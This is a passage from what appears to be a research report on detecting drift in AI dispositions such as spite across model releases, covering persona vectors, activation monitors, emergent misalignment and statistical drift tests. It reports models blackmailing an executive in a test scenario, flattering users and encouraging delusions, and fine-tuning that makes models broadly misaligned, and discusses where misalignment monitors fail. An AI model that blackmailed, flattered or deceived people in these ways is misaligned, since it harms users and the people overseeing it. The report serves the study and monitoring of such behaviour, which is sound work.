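None of these studies tracks spite itself from one release to the next, but some of the data for a first attempt may already exist. Affonso's 38 games include an ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game, and the trial data are public. The published results describe how much models offered, but not how often each release rejected an offer or paid to punish somebody. Anyone could calculate those rates for the Mini and Flash series, where cooperation changed most.

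The results would still mix spite with resentment of unfair offers. Separating the two would require testing each release in a one-shot money-burning game where the targets have done nothing wrong and everyone starts with the same number of points. The Mini and Flash models would again be the natural ones to test first. GPT-5 Mini defects against almost everyone, which raises its score in most of Affonso's cooperation games. Its low cooperation rate would look like plain selfishness if it refused to give up any points to hurt a stranger. If it did give up points and GPT-4o Mini did not, that would be the first real sign of spite growing between releases.

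## Can a model's internal activations show a trait changing during training?

Games and scenarios show how a model behaves, but testers have to guess why. Anyone who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. These numbers determine the next fragment of text it produces. The models discussed below mostly have 7 to 9 billion weights, and for each fragment they compute a list of roughly 4,000 activations at every layer, or step, of the calculation. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, each list gives a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions.

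Many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of a model's activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model tends to show the trait. If spite has such a direction, a developer could measure activations along it at every checkpoint without running any games.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes the best-known method for finding one, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed. For spite, it would work like this:

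1. The tester describes the trait in words, for example as wanting others to be worse off for its own sake.
2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are a spiteful AI" and "You are a kind AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* gives an example from the original study, "What is your view on how to treat animals?"
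3. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction.
4. Another model reads the answers and discards any that don't show what the instruction asked for.
5. The tester averages the activations over the remaining spiteful answers, does the same for the kind ones, and subtracts the second average from the first.

If h₊ is the average for the spiteful answers and h₋ the average for the kind ones, the persona vector is

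v = h₊ − h₋.

To take a reading from a later activation a, the tester projects it onto the vector, which means measuring how far it lies in that direction:

reading = (a · v) / |v|.

Suppose there were only two dimensions, with h₊ = (5, 6) and h₋ = (2, 2). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Before fine-tuning, the model's average activation on some neutral questions is (2, 3), so its reading is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 3.6. Afterwards the average is (4, 4) and the reading is 5.6. The kind answers have a reading of 2.8 and the spiteful ones 7.8, so fine-tuning has moved the model toward spite by 40% of the distance between them. If fine-tuning had instead moved the average to (6, 0), the activations would have changed a lot but not in the direction of spite, and the reading would still be 3.6.

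A vector could also pick up something incidental, such as the length of the answers. Researchers check for this by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers steered a model with a vector for "evil", it wrote about unethical acts, and a vector for sycophancy made it flatter the user. These vectors therefore have a causal effect on the model's behavior.

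### Do the readings predict what training will do?

The researchers tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning both on datasets designed to bring out evil, sycophancy or the invention of facts. Some of the data looked almost harmless, but training on wrong answers to math problems, for example, made models more evil. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The shift along each persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait. However, these datasets were meant to cause large changes, and an ordinary update might cause changes too small for the correlation to be of much use.

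Testers can also use persona vectors before training starts, to estimate how far a proposed dataset would push the model toward a trait. They take readings for the dataset's answers and for the model's own answers to the same prompts. The gap between the two averages is called the projection difference. The researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the samples with the largest gaps showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the samples with the smallest gaps usually showed less.

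Searching the training data with a trait vector still worked after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. For example, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector although they weren't obviously sycophantic. A similar search for spite could find samples that might increase it but that a keyword filter would miss, such as fiction about feuds or customer-service conversations in which the assistant turns curt.

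### Using one vector throughout training

A tester tracking a trait across checkpoints needs a vector that keeps representing that trait as the model changes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors do this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public pretraining checkpoints. A model in pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character named Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the description. They could extract a working vector after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from such early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant toward the same trait.

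The direction changed considerably during pretraining. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. At that similarity, a shift of 10 units along the later direction would register as only 3 on the early vector. A tester who used one early vector throughout might therefore conclude that a trait had faded when only its direction had changed. When the researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, another open model, vectors for evil taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

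A sensible precaution is to extract one vector at the start of the period and another at the end, and take every reading with both. If the readings rise on one vector and fall on the other, the tester can't tell which way the trait changed.

Steering OLMo-3 with the evil vector had less effect after the model had trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The model had become harder to steer toward evil, but it was not necessarily less evil without steering.

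### Monitoring seven traits at once

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that tracks seven traits during fine-tuning: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted a direction for each trait in each of four open models before fine-tuning. They took readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

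The team then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, three times each. Every 10 training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far each of the seven average readings had moved from its starting value. They also asked the model a standard set of questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They labeled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

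Four of the datasets served to train a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven readings. These contained insecure computer code, a few harmful requests mixed with many ordinary ones, bad medical advice, and ordinary math. The other three were for testing, and contained number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. The test runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous:

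| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 of 217 (1.8%) | 5 of 251 (2.0%) |
| A single "evil" persona vector | 8 of 217 (3.7%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 52 of 217 (24.0%) | 5 of 251 (2.0%) |
| Training loss (prediction error in training) | 102 of 217 (47.0%) | 40 of 251 (15.9%) |

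The evil vector flagged almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A shift toward "evil" evidently doesn't always mean that a checkpoint is dangerous, and measuring several traits helps to tell when it does.

A further experiment confirmed that the monitor's predictions depend on more than how much a model changes. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. The models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7–26% for those trained on dangerous advice.

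The internal change usually appears at the same checkpoint as the behavioral change, not before it. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The monitor takes little compute and is best used to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

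The monitor's accuracy also depends on having examples of training that went wrong. Two of the three test datasets contained harmful advice, as did one of the four used to build the monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues added the extreme-sports data to the data used to build the monitor and withheld all the harmful professional advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. For most of the models, few dangerous examples then remained for building the monitor.

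The monitor worked less well outside the conditions it was built for. The main experiments trained only a small add-on to each model, and when the researchers updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibrating it didn't restore its accuracy. This seriously limits its use for tracking spite across versions, because a developer who fine-tunes a spiteful model to make its successor is starting with a model that is already misaligned.

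The seven traits do not include spite or punitiveness. Building an equivalent monitor for spite would require training runs in which spite rises, along with a behavioral test, such as a money-burning game, to measure it at each checkpoint.

### Is spite part of "evil"?

Many studies already use an "evil" vector, but whether it also covers spite depends on the examples used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their examples into four types described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who have challenged one's self-image, harm in the name of a moral ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while attacks on challengers and moralized harm were rare at every checkpoint.

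These two rare types are the closest to vengefulness and punitiveness. An evil vector built from such examples would mostly reflect ruthlessness and cruelty, and a model's activations along it might hardly change if the model became more vindictive. The imbalance comes partly from the prompts. Stories in which someone insults Alex or breaks a rule would probably produce more revenge and punishment, and so a different vector.

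Steering experiments also suggest that antisocial tendencies can change separately. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many narrower features. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative, entitled character and once as an honest, caring one. They then picked three features that were much more active when the model played the first character: "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

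The model rated its likelihood of doing various things on a scale from 1 to 5. Strengthening all three features at once raised its rating for retaliating against a public insult from 2.0 to 3.4, and for reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage from 2.0 to 4.0. Its ratings for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a defect from a car buyer stayed at 1.0. The "acting without consequences" feature alone raised the retaliation rating to 2.4, while the "manipulation and control" feature increased exploitation but not aggression.

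If these results hold more widely, a new version could become more retaliatory without becoming more deceptive, and an average over all antisocial traits would obscure the difference. But the test had only 12 questions, two about aggression and two about deception. The researchers also measured deception with a game in which the model could mislead another player about the payoffs. Its answers didn't change even when a prompt told it to be Machiavellian, so the game may be a poor measure of deception. Steering away from the three features also raised the share of low-benefit harmful acts that the model endorsed in moral dilemmas from 20% to 40%, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction of steering.

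Berg and Lulla also chose three features by their labels ("Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts"). Strengthening these features made the model describe itself as darker but didn't raise its score on the 12 questions about what it would do. A feature labeled "spite" could likewise affect only how a model describes itself.

### Vectors for spite, vengeance and forgiveness

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic extracted vectors for spite and vengefulness, which they treated as emotions rather than traits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive", without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. To get each vector, they averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average across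 all emotions.

They then used the same vectors on the pretrained model and on the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave both versions emotionally difficult and neutral messages, and took readings just before each reply. "Spiteful" was among the emotions whose readings fell most noticeably between the pretrained and finished models. This comparison of one spite vector at two training stages is close to the measurement a continuity study needs.

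But this is weak evidence that the disposition shrank. Readings for "playful" and "enthusiastic" also fell, while those for "brooding" and "gloomy" rose, so the model may just have become more subdued. The researchers also assumed that the vectors kept their meaning through the later training, which is plausible but not certain.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A high reading for "vengeful" might therefore reflect text about revenge rather than a vengeful disposition. Taking readings just before the reply reduces this problem, since they predicted the reply's emotional content much better than readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). Even so, the "angry" vector was active when Claude refused to help design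 features that would exploit children. A reading may therefore not distinguish hostility from moral disapproval, which is a problem for measuring punitiveness.

In a version of the blackmail scenario, moderately steering Claude's activations toward anger made it blackmail the executive more often. With stronger steering, it sometimes exposed his affair to the whole company at once and so lost its leverage. This looks like revenge, because it hurt him without helping Claude. The researchers think extreme anger disrupted Claude's planning. Both explanations may be true, but the result at least shows that changing activations can turn a calculated threat into pointless harm.

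Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector in Qwen 2.5 7B for forgiveness, the opposite of vengefulness. They defined it as giving second chances instead of holding grudges or punishing people permanently. When they steered the model toward forgiveness, a judge model rated its answers as more forgiving in every game they tried. But its choices became less forgiving in a trust game after a betrayal, a game with costly punishment and a game about choosing partners. In the trust game, it wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent the other player a cautious sum of about $30.

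A vector built from a model's statements can fail to capture its behavior. For spite, testers could build the vector from choices, by comparing activations when a model pays to harm a stranger with activations when it declines. They would need to vary the labels and wording, as in the games themselves.

A low reading for forgiveness doesn't mean a model is vengeful. Sun and Zhang built a vector for altruism. Steering toward it increased the model's average gift in a game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but steering strongly away from it didn't reliably make the model more selfish. A trait and its opposite may have separate directions in the model's activations, so testers should measure spite directly, not as the absence of kindness.

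### When the successor has different weights

The comparisons so far have mostly been within one model, or between training stages that share weights. A successor trained from scratch is much harder to compare with the old model, because the same position in the two models' activation vectors need not represent the same thing, and the vectors may differ in length.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old model's spite vector was (3, 4). If the new model's spite vector were (4, −3), moving along it would change the reading on the old vector by (4 × 3 − 3 × 4)/5 = 0. The old vector would then give the same reading for the new model's most spiteful answers as for its kindest ones.

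The straightforward solution is to extract a new vector from the successor with the same method. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this when they repeated their study on Apertus. *Gemotions*, a project on Hugging Face, did it for Anthropic's 171 emotions on Google's Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 new stories. The method can be reused, but that doesn't make readings from different models comparable. A reading of 5.6 might be high in one model and low in another. Among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues monitored, the typical size of the activations varied about 80-fold.

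To make the models comparable, the researchers divided each model's drift by the typical size of its activations. In all four models, fine-tuning mostly lowered the readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and raised those for power-seeking. The main direction of change in each model had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.96 with the direction for all four together. Harmful fine-tuning seems to leave a roughly similar pattern in different models when each trait is defined using the model's own vectors.

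A monitor that relied on the similarity still didn't transfer reliably. The team calibrated one on the four smaller models and tried it on two larger ones without adjustment. It worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, even though a smaller Qwen 2.5 was among the models used to build it. Replacing its statistical model with a simpler, linear one cut the share missed to 34.5%, and recalibrating on the larger Qwen's own training runs cut it to 16.4%. A developer would therefore probably need to recalibrate for each new generation.

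Another possibility is to map one model's activation space onto the other's. Testers would give both models the same texts, record a pair of activations for each text, and find the matrix W that best satisfies

W × (old activation) ≈ new activation.

The old spite vector v then becomes Wv in the new model. In the example, the matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) turns (3, 4) into (4, −3), which is the new model's spite vector. With real models the fit is only approximate, and it could be worst for spite. If the shared texts contain little spite, a matrix can fit them very well and still get the spite direction wrong. Testers can check by extracting a spite vector directly from the new model and comparing it with Wv. If the two point the same way and both steer the new model toward spite, the mapping is probably sound.

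Even a vector from the right model can lose accuracy. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper, found that a trait such as assertiveness had a different direction depending on which character the model was playing when the vector was extracted. These differences affected how well the vectors worked for monitoring and steering. Researchers usually extract vectors from the default assistant, so an old vector may become less accurate if a new release has a somewhat different default character. Testers could extract vectors under several characters in both versions, then check whether the comparison gives the same result with each.

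### One scale for internal readings and answers

A comparison between models needs fixed points that mean the same in both. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, show how to set them, although they compared a model's internal readings with its own answers and not with another model. They wrote short accounts of 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the sentence explaining why a person acted. One version might say that the person wanted to harm somebody, and another that they acted out of duty. Such texts supply the fixed points. If r₀ is the average reading for texts that state the opposite motive and r₁ the average for texts that state the motive itself, then

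score = (reading − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

A score of 0 means the reading matches the first set of texts, and 1 means it matches the second. In the earlier example, the reading was 2.8 for the kind answers and 7.8 for the spiteful ones, so a reading of 5.6 gives a score of 0.56. If those two figures were 10 and 60 in a new model, a reading of 38 would also give 0.56. The formula works equally well for ratings that a model states in its answers.

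Wu and Shi used it to study how Google's Gemma 4 12B judges a whistleblower. In their scenario, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The model rates the doctor's possible motives from 1 to 6. At the point where it is about to give a number, the researchers recorded both its internal reading and the rating it was going to give. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the scores were:

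| Possible motive | Internal score | Stated score |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

Gemma attributed less malice to the doctor than people who read about the same case did. Its internal malice scores were also low, and their small differences from its stated scores could easily be chance. This suggests that Gemma had not learned to hide malice it detected. It overstated the doctor's good motives instead. The internal score can detect malice, since it rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario said outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague.

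Testers could compare both kinds of score across two releases by using the same texts as fixed points for each. Suppose the stated score for spite falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the new version. If the internal score also falls, the trait has probably weakened. If the internal score stays at 0.5, the change may be only in the model's answers. The two scores can diverge in practice, as Kaplan (2026) found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, where a reasoning model's internal readings moved while its answers barely changed.

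However, Gemma's scores measure the motives it attributes to others, not its own spite. A model could be quick to see malice in others and never act maliciously, or the reverse. Sun and Zhang found that a vector for a model's own altruism differs in part from one for the altruism it expects of other players, and the same may be true of spite. To measure a model's own spite with this method, testers would need fixed-point texts in which the assistant itself harms someone, with versions that differ only in whether the assistant wants to prevent future cheating, get even, or see the other party suffer.

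## How large must a difference between versions be before it counts as drift?

Two samples of answers from the same model rarely get the same score. A difference between versions therefore counts as drift only if it is larger than an unchanged model would produce by chance on the same test. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this chance variation "baseline behavioural drift" and notes that researchers who haven't measured it can't tell a real effect from noise. Kaplan reviewed earlier studies of change in commercial models and found none that stated the smallest change it could have detected.

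### Checking a test against an unchanged model

Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, treats a test of dispositions like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, weighs objects of known mass, and works out the smallest difference the scale can show. For a language model, the equivalent steps are:

1. Both versions answer the same questions, and the tester compares their answers question by question. A question that provokes most models then affects both scores alike.
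2. In a null test, one unchanged model answers everything twice. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise.
3. The tester fine-tunes copies of a model on data with a known share of harmful examples, to check that the test detects a change that is really there.
4. A judge model scores the same answers twice, which shows how much of the noise comes from the judge and how much from the model being tested.
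5. If the test finds no change, the tester reports how large a drift it could have missed.

Kaplan tried this on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. The test included 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline computing power its task doesn't need, 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests that it should refuse. None concerned spite, retaliation or punishment, so the results show what a careful test can detect, not how spiteful these models are.

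In the null test, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The differences went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.6 points. Kaplan ran 40 such pairs, and in two of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which could have been mistaken for drift even though the model had not changed. Chance predicts two such results in 40, and a developer who compares two versions on 20 dispositions should expect about one false alarm.

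The best protection against a false finding of drift is to repeat a surprising result with new questions. In a preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning lowered Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions and repeated the test, the fall was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when testers choose a disposition to retest because it showed a large effect.

The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the noise. When it scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so a tester who wants more precision should write more questions before paying for a better judge.

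### Why six wordings are not six questions

Each self-interest question came in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts. These are worth less than 180 separate questions, because a model that declines extra computing power in one wording will usually decline it in the others. If there are m wordings of each question, and the answers to them have a correlation of ρ with each other, the useful sample size shrinks by a factor of

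1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A correlation of ρ = 0.4 between six wordings multiplies the variance by 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so 180 answers give as much information as 60 independent ones. If ρ = 1, they give as much as 30. In Kaplan's comparisons, the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three.

Kaplan's remedy is to treat each question, with all its wordings, as one unit of evidence. A program draws 30 questions at random from the 30 available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the versions. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

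The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's blackmail study, which ran each model 100 times in the same scenario. A hundred runs give a fairly accurate blackmail rate for that scenario, but they are closer to a single test question as evidence of how readily a model would coerce people in general. Kaplan makes a similar criticism of a well-known test of emergent misalignment, which has only eight questions.

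### The smallest change a test can detect

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. By convention, testers report a drift if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. But if the true drift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measurement will fall short of that line half the time, since chance lowers it as often as it raises it. To cross the line 80% of the time, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

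minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

For Qwen with reasoning on, the standard error for self-interest was about 1.1 points. A measured change of 2.3 points would therefore count as drift, but the test reliably detects only true drifts of about 3.2 points or more. A tester who considers a missed change worse than a false alarm can aim for a 90% chance of detection, which raises the 3.2-point minimum by 16%.

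The smallest drift a test can detect depends heavily on how much the model's answers vary. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for variation, and 30 questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. Qwen with reasoning off gave the aligned answer about 85% of the time and Llama about 63%. For these, the smallest drift the same 30 questions could detect was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions, so detecting a drift of 5 points would take between 50 and 140. With the 35 harmful requests, which had only one wording each, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

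### Rare behavior takes thousands of questions

If current assistants are spiteful at all, they probably show it rarely, and changes in rare behavior are expensive to measure. Suppose an old version pays to hurt an innocent stranger in 1% of test cases and its successor does so in 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, each version has to answer about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

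independent questions. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Other changes need very different numbers:

| Old version | New version | Independent questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

If the testers use several wordings of each question and the correlation between them triples the variance, they need 6,900 answers instead of 2,300. Kaplan applies the same arithmetic to published research on emergent misalignment, where rates in open models are often below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model, so most such comparisons are too small to be informative about a single model and a single change.

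A model can also score zero and still be spiteful occasionally. If its true rate of spite is 3%, it has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent trials without a spiteful act. A clean record over 100 trials therefore rules out rates above roughly 3% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%, which could matter a great deal in a system that handles millions of disputes.

Testers need fewer questions if they choose situations in which the behavior is more common. Kaplan recommends questions on which a model starts well away from either end of the scale. In a money-burning game, making it cheaper to hurt the other player might raise the two rates to 10% and 20%, and 200 questions would then be enough. Having the other player cheat first might also raise them, but the test would then measure retaliation, which could change between versions while unprovoked spite stayed the same.

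### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

To check that the method detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Kaplan trained one copy of each model on only correct answers, and for the other copies replaced a known share of these with harmful answers to the same questions. The harmful answers were only subtly bad and had nothing to do with the self-interest questions that followed.

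Kaplan compared each copy with the one trained on correct answers, not with the original model, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behavior. After training on correct medical advice, the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. If Kaplan had used the original model as the baseline, these drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

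The table shows how much aligned answers on self-interest fell and how much an internal reading for power-seeking changed. Kaplan took that reading using trait directions from Nghiem and colleagues.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
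| Llama (points) | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading (% of its full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

At 75% harmful data, the same Qwen weights had drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with it off. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off. Meanwhile, the internal reading moved steadily as the share of harmful data grew.

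A little reasoning hid most of the change. In another experiment at 75% harmful data, Kaplan limited Qwen to 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, and the drift fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced it from 23 points to 15, though this estimate is less certain. The model didn't seem to be hiding harmful intentions, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

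Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's earlier safety training. Finally, reasoning moves every version's score toward the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences. This ceiling effect can't account for most of a 30-point gap. The other two explanations probably both contribute, since meaningless filler seemed to hide some of the drift and real reasoning clearly hid more. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help separate them.

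A comparison between versions has to account for whether reasoning is on or off. A developer who tested the old version with reasoning off and the new one with it on could mistake the effect of the setting for an improvement in the model. If an update made a model more vindictive, a test with reasoning on might miss the change, while customers who turn reasoning off to save money would encounter it. Testing both ways takes little effort compared with the problems it could prevent.

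The internal readings have weaknesses too. Training Qwen on correct medical advice also shifted its power-seeking reading, though the model behaved no worse on self-interest. That shift was about double the additional shift from harmful advice. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Internal readings therefore also need a null test. This requires repeating the training, which only the company can do for a commercial model.

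### What "no change" can mean

Two of Kaplan's comparisons found no statistically significant drift in self-interest. At 75% harmful data with reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so any drift in the answers was small. At 25% harmful data with reasoning off, the interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3, which is compatible with a sizable loss of alignment. A study that reported only "no significant change" for both would hide this difference.

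Even the tighter result is less precise than its confidence interval implies, because the interval leaves out variation between servers. Kaplan measured some of the copies on different rented servers, and the unmodified Qwen's score varied by up to about 3 points between them. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens during long reasoning and asked the question again, which probably hid some of the drift.

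Combining several dispositions into one score can also hide a change. In the preliminary run, self-interest fell by 18 points, but the average over seven dispositions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

### When a model changes under the same name

Kaplan had the weights and could keep them fixed. Researchers who test commercial models over the internet identify the model by name, and the company can replace the weights or change the software around them without changing the name.

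The largest change was in ChatGPT-5. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional beliefs in 20-turn conversations with it. They compared their October 2025 results with tests from that August that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name in OpenAI's API. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, as positive behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

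Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and the August figures came from an earlier project, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise. A difference in procedure probably doesn't explain it either, since ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months. Users had some notice of the change, because the name ended in "latest" and OpenAI meant it to follow the version in the ChatGPT app.

Another case is much less convincing, though the change looks equally dramatic. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an AI agent that could answer in 11 styles and gradually came to favor the ones GPT-4o judged better. Liu measured how strongly the preferences the agent learned on one kind of task carried over to another. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although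 the model's name included a fixed date. Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

But when Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the effect was back at about 1.0. An update could have been reversed, but a technical fault is a simpler explanation. The agent chooses its styles partly at random, so eight results of exactly zero suggest that something failed, such as GPT-4o's verdicts never reaching the agent. Liu had reached GPT-4o through an outside company's service, which could also have failed. A null test on the same day, or a look at the raw verdicts, might have shown which explanation was right.

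Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put the same moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August. Anthropic's documentation describes the model as a fixed snapshot whose weights don't change, but with reasoning off, the effect of option order fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. The effect of asking whether the model "approves" or "opposes" stayed at 0.273. By August, the model had also begun refusing to answer two dilemmas involving veterinary care.

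The halving comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed similar falls of 41% and 48%. Huang couldn't identify the cause. According to Anthropic, the software that runs a model, including its safety filters, can change even when the weights don't. Such a change could easily distort the results of a spite test that always listed the harmful option last.

Huang also sent three models the same prompts twice, days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. Testers therefore can't use one model's noise estimate for another, and should run the null test separately on the old version and its successor.

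### A bias that outlasted the models

A preference can persist while its size changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five companies whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, when the founders differed only in name and university. The study covered 248,400 requests over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 combinations of model and date.

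Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way and under the same name a year later. It still favored elite universities, but the preference was about four-fifths of its original size. The successors of the retired models also favored elite universities, but to different degrees. In one of them, the preference affected whether it invested at all more than how much it invested.

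This is better evidence of continuity than most game results, because the models responded to the same feature in the same direction. But every model in the study had this preference, and Facchini suggests that such shared biases come from similar training data. A vengeful tendency found in only one model might not carry over to its next version as reliably.

The companies gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or withdrawing a model. A tester who waits for the successor may find the old version gone, and old scores are a poor substitute if the questions, software or judge have changed since. It is safer to run both versions within the same few days, with their questions mixed together and the same software. Repeating the null test some weeks apart would also show how much results can vary over time under the same model name.

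Chatbots with web access can also vary because the news changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected chatbots' ratings of presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For Gemini and three configurations of Claude, ratings given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. The same chatbots differed from other chatbots by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. Some of the change over time may have been a reasonable response to the news. The averages also ignore the direction of each difference, so ordinary variation between runs would put them above zero even if nothing had changed.

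### Eight points between generations

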